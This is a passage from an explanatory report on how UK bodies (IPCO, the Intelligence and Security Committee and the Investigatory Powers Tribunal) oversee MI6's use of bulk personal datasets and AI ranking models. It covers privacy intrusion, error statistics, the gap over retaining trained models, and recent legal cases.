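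Exploitation covers who receives the ranking, whether they understand the tool's limits, and how they report any resulting harm. The Panel also asks about results that pass into another model, or back into the same one, without a person checking them. If analysts investigate only the highest-ranked people, every new smuggler they find will come from that group. Retraining on those cases could reinforce the model's original bias.

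The overall evaluation repeats most of these points and adds one about automation. If a result triggers more data collection or another AI tool, the Panel asks whether human judgement is involved. For MI6, this could mean asking whether an analyst considers a list of people or the list automatically starts searches on everyone near the top.

The Panel gives no scores or pass marks, and it states that the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality. The Panel also cannot constrain Judicial Commissioners. An agency with poor answers could therefore go ahead if it met the legal test, though an inspector using the same questions would more easily see where its reasoning was weak.

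### Does analysis intrude if nobody reads the data?

Proportionality depends partly on how intrusive the analysis is. In the travel example, no analyst would see most of the two million records. A good ranking might even reduce how many files analysts read, because without it they might open thousands to find the same few people. This is the best argument for treating machine analysis as less intrusive.

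Marion Oswald, one of the researchers behind the 2023 framework, argues that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if the analysis is automated and no one sees the data, Computer Weekly reported. The 2016 Act is closer to this position than to the idea that only reading the data is intrusive, since an agency needs authority to retain a bulk dataset even if it never examines it. Unlike storage, analysis by a model also produces a judgement about each person, which staff can look up later.

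The Panel treats human inspection as one factor among many. Inspection exposes private data to people, but it also gives them a chance to catch the model's mistakes. The Panel therefore asks whether an agency could reduce inspection or ought to increase it.

Oswald also co-wrote a 2025 study for the Institute on public attitudes to human and machine intrusion, which included discussions with a public panel. Only one in ten people supported national security agencies collecting data for predictive tools, and people also worried about accuracy and fairness. This is relevant to a tool like the travel model, but it does not settle the question about privacy. Someone may oppose a predictive tool because it could wrongly identify them, even if they don't mind a machine reading their records.

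### The case for stricter limits

In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the broadest attack on the current rules, published in November 2026, Privacy International argued that exemptions from data protection, human rights and equality laws leave the agencies with too few effective safeguards. The exemption in Part 4 is a good example of the problem. People can hardly use their right to challenge a decision they do not know about, and the agency can itself set that right aside if national security requires. Their protection then depends almost entirely on the agency and its overseers.

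The group also found "significant gaps" in the 2016 Act. It argued in *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* that models undermine existing safeguards because they retain what they learn and their reasoning is opaque. Opacity makes the rules for selecting data harder to follow, because if an analyst cannot tell why a model ranked someone highly, it is hard to show that opening that person's file is necessary.

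Privacy International fears a shift from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones, which it compares to moving from spearfishing to trawling. This contrast overstates the change, because MI6 was already using bulk datasets to identify people of possible interest before 2015. But AI could make such searches much cheaper and apply them to far more people.

The group wants Parliament to strengthen existing safeguards and prohibit some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. A ban with no national security exemption would go well beyond section 96. It would matter most if software could make decisions by itself, such as putting someone on a watchlist. The ban would cover the travel model only if it also applied to decisions in which a person merely approves the software's choice.

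Privacy International's account of what the agencies do is less reliable than its legal claims, which anyone can check against the statutes. Freedom of information law does not give the public access to the agencies' records, so Privacy International relied on official statements, police use of AI, foreign agencies' practices and what commercial tools can do. It acknowledges this and says only that British agencies "likely" use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. The companion essay goes further and concludes that they operate with "few guardrails or consequences", which gives too little weight to the warrant system.

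The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the report. In an older paper, *National Security*, it defended the combination of Part 4 and the 2016 Act as having privacy at its heart and "unprecedented independent oversight". This general defence of the system predates Privacy International's argument about AI.

Some members of Parliament also want new legislation, though not specifically for the agencies. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called the law on AI "patchy and confused". It recommended an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also credited the government with taking important steps to reduce some risks, especially around national security.

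### Models that outlast their training data

No public rule specifically covers what an agency must do with a trained model once its authority to hold the training data ends. The Part 7A code does not mention the problem. Section 219 of the 2016 Act provides for decisions about the material held under a Part 7 warrant when the warrant ends, but does not mention models. The Panel asks about deletion policies for data and results, but not for the model itself.

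Data protection law might fill part of the gap. If a model can reproduce passages about identifiable people, it arguably contains personal data, and the principle against keeping such data longer than necessary would apply. The agency could still claim the national security exemption from that principle.

The gap matters most for a model that can reproduce records or recognise particular people, because keeping the model could let the agency retain information it would otherwise have to destroy.

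## Who checks the agencies, and what they can see

The agency that runs a dataset search or an AI tool makes most decisions about it internally. IPCO, the Intelligence and Security Committee and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can all see secret material, but they depend heavily on the agencies to tell them what exists.

### IPCO's approvals and inspections

IPCO reported that in 2024 the Judicial Commissioners considered 90 class warrants for bulk personal datasets and refused one. They approved all 69 specific warrants. They refused 13 applications that year across all powers and public authorities.

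The low number of refusals could mean that agencies prepare their applications well, or that judges rarely disagree with ministers. Some evidence suggests that judges push back without formally refusing. In 93 cases a Commissioner asked for more information, and most of those applicants got approval after supplying it or revising the application.

The warrant totals combine the three agencies, so MI6's share is unknown. Because one class warrant can cover any number of datasets, the totals also don't show how many datasets the agencies hold, or how often staff search them. The breakdown for 2024 has no entry for Part 7A, which was in force for the last 11 weeks of the year. IPCO would not disclose whether any agency had used the power to keep health records, though it said it had found no breach of the safeguards for them.

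IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities, from MI6 to local councils. In 2024 it carried out 393 inspections, including 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence and four of the departments that issue warrants. Members of the Technology Advisory Panel joined inspections at all three intelligence agencies. This helps when inspecting AI, because an inspector trained to read warrant paperwork may not be able to judge whether a model works.

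IPCO found that the agencies relied on the full list of operational purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. It accepted that these warrants met the legal test, but questioned whether some purposes on the list were too general, at least for bulk interception. No agency had ever applied to modify a purpose. IPCO thought this might be because the wording was vague or because the agencies needed to respond quickly to a crisis.

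### The documents the Foreign Office withheld

Inspectors also review authorisations under section 7 of the 1994 Act, which MI6 uses for acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. During a visit to the Foreign Office in November 2023, they learned of documents cited in some section 7 applications. They asked to see the documents, but the Foreign Office refused and offered a summary of the Foreign Secretary's conclusions instead.

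On 3 July 2024, the day before the general election, David Cameron, then Foreign Secretary, upheld the refusal, saying the documents were outside IPCO's remit. According to IPCO, no public authority had ever refused the Commissioner a document before. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, sent the next Foreign Secretary his own legal analysis and formally requested the documents under his powers to compel disclosure. IPCO received them in September 2024, and the Foreign Office promptly supplied similar documents when asked.

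No judge approves a section 7 authorisation beforehand, so inspection is the main independent check on it. If the refusal had stood, a minister could have decided how much of the reasoning an inspector saw. IPCO insisted that it alone decides which documents are relevant to its work.

### What the error figures show

Agencies must report their breaches of the 2016 Act to IPCO, which calls them "errors". The three agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222 the year before. MI6 reported 14, of which six involved bulk personal datasets. IPCO publishes the dataset errors for each agency:

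| Agency | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI5 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 20 | 43 | 113 |
| MI6 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| GCHQ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MI5's figure rose sharply because it began to audit more closely the reasons its staff recorded for examining datasets. Most of the errors were typing mistakes in the details of a person of interest or in an identifier such as a phone number. Because closer auditing can raise the figure, a low one is not good evidence of compliance. MI6 may have made fewer mistakes than MI5, but it may also have run fewer searches or looked less hard for errors. Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate without the number of searches.

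IPCO thought the agencies had a strong culture of reporting their own errors, and said none of the errors it examined in 2024 showed a systemic failure or an attempt to get around the safeguards. It also finds some errors during its inspections. Staff can report serious concerns directly to IPCO, which could help expose faults in an AI tool that managers had missed. IPCO received three such disclosures in 2024, none of them about an intelligence agency.

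The Commissioner must tell a person about an error only if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. No error met this standard in 2024. Four did in 2025 across all the authorities IPCO oversees, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

IPCO's report for 2025, published on 29 October 2026, includes a case relevant to automated analysis, though it involved GCHQ and IPCO did not attribute it to AI. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reported that GCHQ had used an unreliable method of "target discovery", or finding previously unknown people who may be of interest. One internet application worked in an unusual way that GCHQ did not know about, and the method linked innocent people to terrorism. On five occasions, police or border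 officers stopped and detained people at ports or airports and took their biometrics and the contents of their devices.

IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted quickly once it knew. If that is right, approval beforehand would probably not have caught the fault either. A model that ranks people could fail in the same way on data unlike the data its developers had tested it on. In that case, checks on live results would matter more than the original warrant.

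IPCO was more critical of GCHQ's handling of removable storage, such as USB sticks and external drives. GCHQ estimated that it could not account for thousands of devices, some of which may hold data obtained under the 2016 Act. IPCO had asked MI5 and GCHQ to review their devices in 2023, and by the 2025 report it was "disappointed" at how long GCHQ had taken. A GCHQ spokesperson told Martin that the tracking system had been inadequate and that the agency had since acted on all the recommendations. There is no suggestion that the devices reached an adversary.

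### When IPCO and the agencies disagree about the law

A dispute over phone and internet records shows the strength and the limits of the Commissioner's position. Communications data shows who contacted whom, when and how, but not what they said. Under the 2018 code on this data, authorities were not supposed to invite telecoms companies to hand it over voluntarily by relying on data protection exemptions. MI5 and GCHQ had made arrangements with companies that were telecoms operators for at least part of their business. The two agencies argued that no exemption was needed, because the public could learn from the statutes that companies may share data with the agencies.

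IPCO reported that the Commissioner called this argument "wholly unrealistic", since few customers know the legislation or would expect a company to volunteer their confidential data. He found that MI5 and GCHQ had made a relevant error by not having regard to the code. But he accepted that the rule was close to unworkable, because an agency often cannot know whether a company holds the data as a telecoms operator. The government removed the rule from the next code.

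His reasoning could also affect Part 7A, which depends on what privacy people can reasonably expect. If the possibility of lawful disclosure does not lower that expectation for phone records, an agency would struggle to argue that it does for a dataset used to train a model.

### IPCO's resources and independence

The Home Secretary allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO had also taken on several new duties without extra money, including oversight of Parts 7A and 7B. In October 2024, the month Part 7A began, it reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and the time each works from 90 days a year to 80, which cut their total available time by about 23%.

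IPCO said the new arrangement would not reduce its authorisation service, but warned that further cuts might force it to inspect less often or less thoroughly. This would be a poor time to do so, because AI can allow an agency to do more analysis without more staff.

The Home Secretary sets the Commissioner's budget and also issues MI5's warrants, which is awkward. The conflict is less direct for MI6, whose warrants normally come from the Foreign Secretary. The Prime Minister appoints the Commissioner, and approved a third three-year term for Leveson from October 2025, according to the government's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner Reappointment*.

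The Prime Minister decides, in consultation with IPCO, whether anything must be left out of the published annual report. IPCO used to give each intelligence agency its own chapter. It merged these in the report for 2023 and organised the next one by theme, because its research found that repetition was putting readers off. The new format is easier to read but makes it harder to follow MI6 from year to year. The table of errors is now one of the few places where MI6's record appears separately.

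The 2024 Act also added IPCO to the list of security bodies in freedom of information law. Information that comes from IPCO or relates to it is now absolutely exempt from disclosure under that law, even if another public authority holds it. What the public learns now depends on the judgement of the Commissioner and the Prime Minister. The Commissioner has said he still intends to be as open as he can without harming operations or national security.

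### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The Committee can ask broader questions than IPCO, such as whether MI6 spends its AI budget well or has a sensible policy on buying commercial models. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the head of an agency must give the Committee the information it requests unless the Secretary of State vetoes disclosure. The Committee can normally examine an operation only if the Prime Minister agrees that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. It can make recommendations but cannot order an agency to do anything.

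The Committee's inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees after the 2001 attacks on the United States, which covered MI6, ran into these limits. The government would not let it question some of the officers involved, so in 2018 the Committee ended the inquiry early. An inquiry into a failed AI tool could face the same problem if the only people who knew what had gone wrong were the engineers and analysts who used it.

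The Prime Minister nominates the Committee's members, after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The Committee must send each report to the Prime Minister before publication. After consulting the Committee, the Prime Minister can require it to remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. This gives the Prime Minister influence over timing as well as content. The Committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it did not appear until July 2020, after the general election.

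The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists seven organisations in its remit: the three agencies, and intelligence or security bodies in the Ministry of Defence, the Cabinet Office and the Home Office. The Committee had long objected that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, which gave a department it partly oversees control of its resources.

The Intelligence and Security Committee said in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) that its governance, resourcing and remit suffered from "long-standing inadequacy", but it welcomed "first signs of action". In a brief reply, *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025*, the Prime Minister, Starmer (2025), thanked the Committee and welcomed its "independent and important oversight", but did not mention its staffing or powers.

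During the period that report covers, the Committee worked on the bill that became the 2024 Act and began an inquiry into cloud technologies. The inquiry could be relevant to MI6's AI work, since the service has said that cloud computing supports it. The Committee also receives the annual report on Part 7A categories, so it is better placed than the rest of Parliament to notice if the agencies are using the low-privacy rules more widely than ministers predicted.

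### The Tribunal and the bulk-data cases

Anyone who believes an intelligence agency has acted unlawfully towards them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. They do not need proof, which would be very hard to obtain. The agencies must give the Tribunal the documents it asks for, and it can examine them in hearings closed to the complainant. If it finds against an agency, it can cancel a warrant, order the destruction of records and award compensation. A complainant who loses is usually told only that the Tribunal has not found in their favour, so they do not learn whether the agency held information on them lawfully or held none.

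Campaign groups have used the Tribunal and other courts mainly to challenge whole systems of surveillance. Privacy International brought the case most relevant to MI6's datasets after the 2015 disclosure. In October 2016 the Tribunal ruled that all three agencies had breached the right to privacy by holding bulk personal datasets under rules the public could not know about. It found that the system had complied with the Convention since March 2015, when the practice became public, by which time oversight had improved. It postponed deciding whether the system was proportionate.

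Part 7 has since replaced the rules at issue in that case, but the principle could still matter for AI. The Tribunal objected that people could not tell from public rules what the agencies might do with their data. A similar objection could apply to keeping a model that can reproduce personal records, because no public rule specifically covers this.

In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a different power, bulk interception, which is mainly GCHQ's work. The case, brought by Big Brother Watch, Liberty, Privacy International and others, concerned the law before the 2016 Act. The court's Grand Chamber accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but found three faults in the British system. Ministers authorised the interception without independent approval, warrant applications did not specify the categories of search term, and staff could use terms linked to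 a particular person without prior internal authorisation. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

The judgment addressed whether automated processing intrudes on privacy, though it did not deal with datasets or modern AI. The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage, from the first collection of data to its use by an analyst, and that the interference grows as the process continues. On that view, using a model to analyse records that no one has read is an intrusion, though usually a smaller one than having an analyst examine someone's file.

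In January 2023 the Tribunal ruled on a complaint by Liberty and Privacy International about MI5's storage of data obtained under warrants. It found that MI5 had held data unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019 because it lacked proper controls on keeping and deleting data, and that senior staff should have dealt with the problem sooner. The Home Secretary had also continued to approve warrants without making adequate enquiries. The Tribunal declined to cancel the warrants or award compensation. The case did not involve MI6 or AI, but it showed that a minister can accept an agency's incorrect assurances about storage, a weakness in the warrant system that applies to all three agencies.

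Liberty has also challenged the 2016 Act itself, including its rules on bulk personal datasets. The High Court rejected the main human-rights claim in July 2019, holding that the Act's safeguards, taken together, were sufficient. In August 2023 the Court of Appeal allowed part of Liberty's appeal, on the protection of journalists' material. IPCO now approves searches of material intercepted or hacked in bulk when they are meant to identify journalists' confidential material or sources. These rulings predate Parts 7A and 7B, so they do not cover the low-privacy category or its use for machine learning.

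### Whether the overseers get accurate answers

All these bodies rely on the agencies to give truthful evidence, and MI5 recently failed to do so in a case about "Agent X", an MI5 informant whose former partner accused him of abuse. MI5 told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that he was an informant, but an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that he was (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*).

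In July 2025 the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled it, the Tribunal and the Commissioner, according to Starmer's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025). The Commissioner then investigated and produced secret and public versions of a report a year later (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5.

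In the MI5 case, a journalist knew what the officer had said and could contradict the agency's account. An analyst's searches or a model's training would rarely have such a witness, so an overseer would need logs and technical tests that did not depend on the agency's own account. The case did not involve datasets, and it is not evidence that MI6 has misled anyone.

The Tribunal has become less willing to accept official secrecy without question. On 19 November 2026 it confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice about its encrypted iCloud storage, although the government argued that confirming this would harm national security. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) describes this as the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The case does not concern MI6's datasets, and the Tribunal will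 still hear crucial parts in private, but future claimants can cite it as a precedent when asking the Tribunal to examine whether secrecy is necessary.
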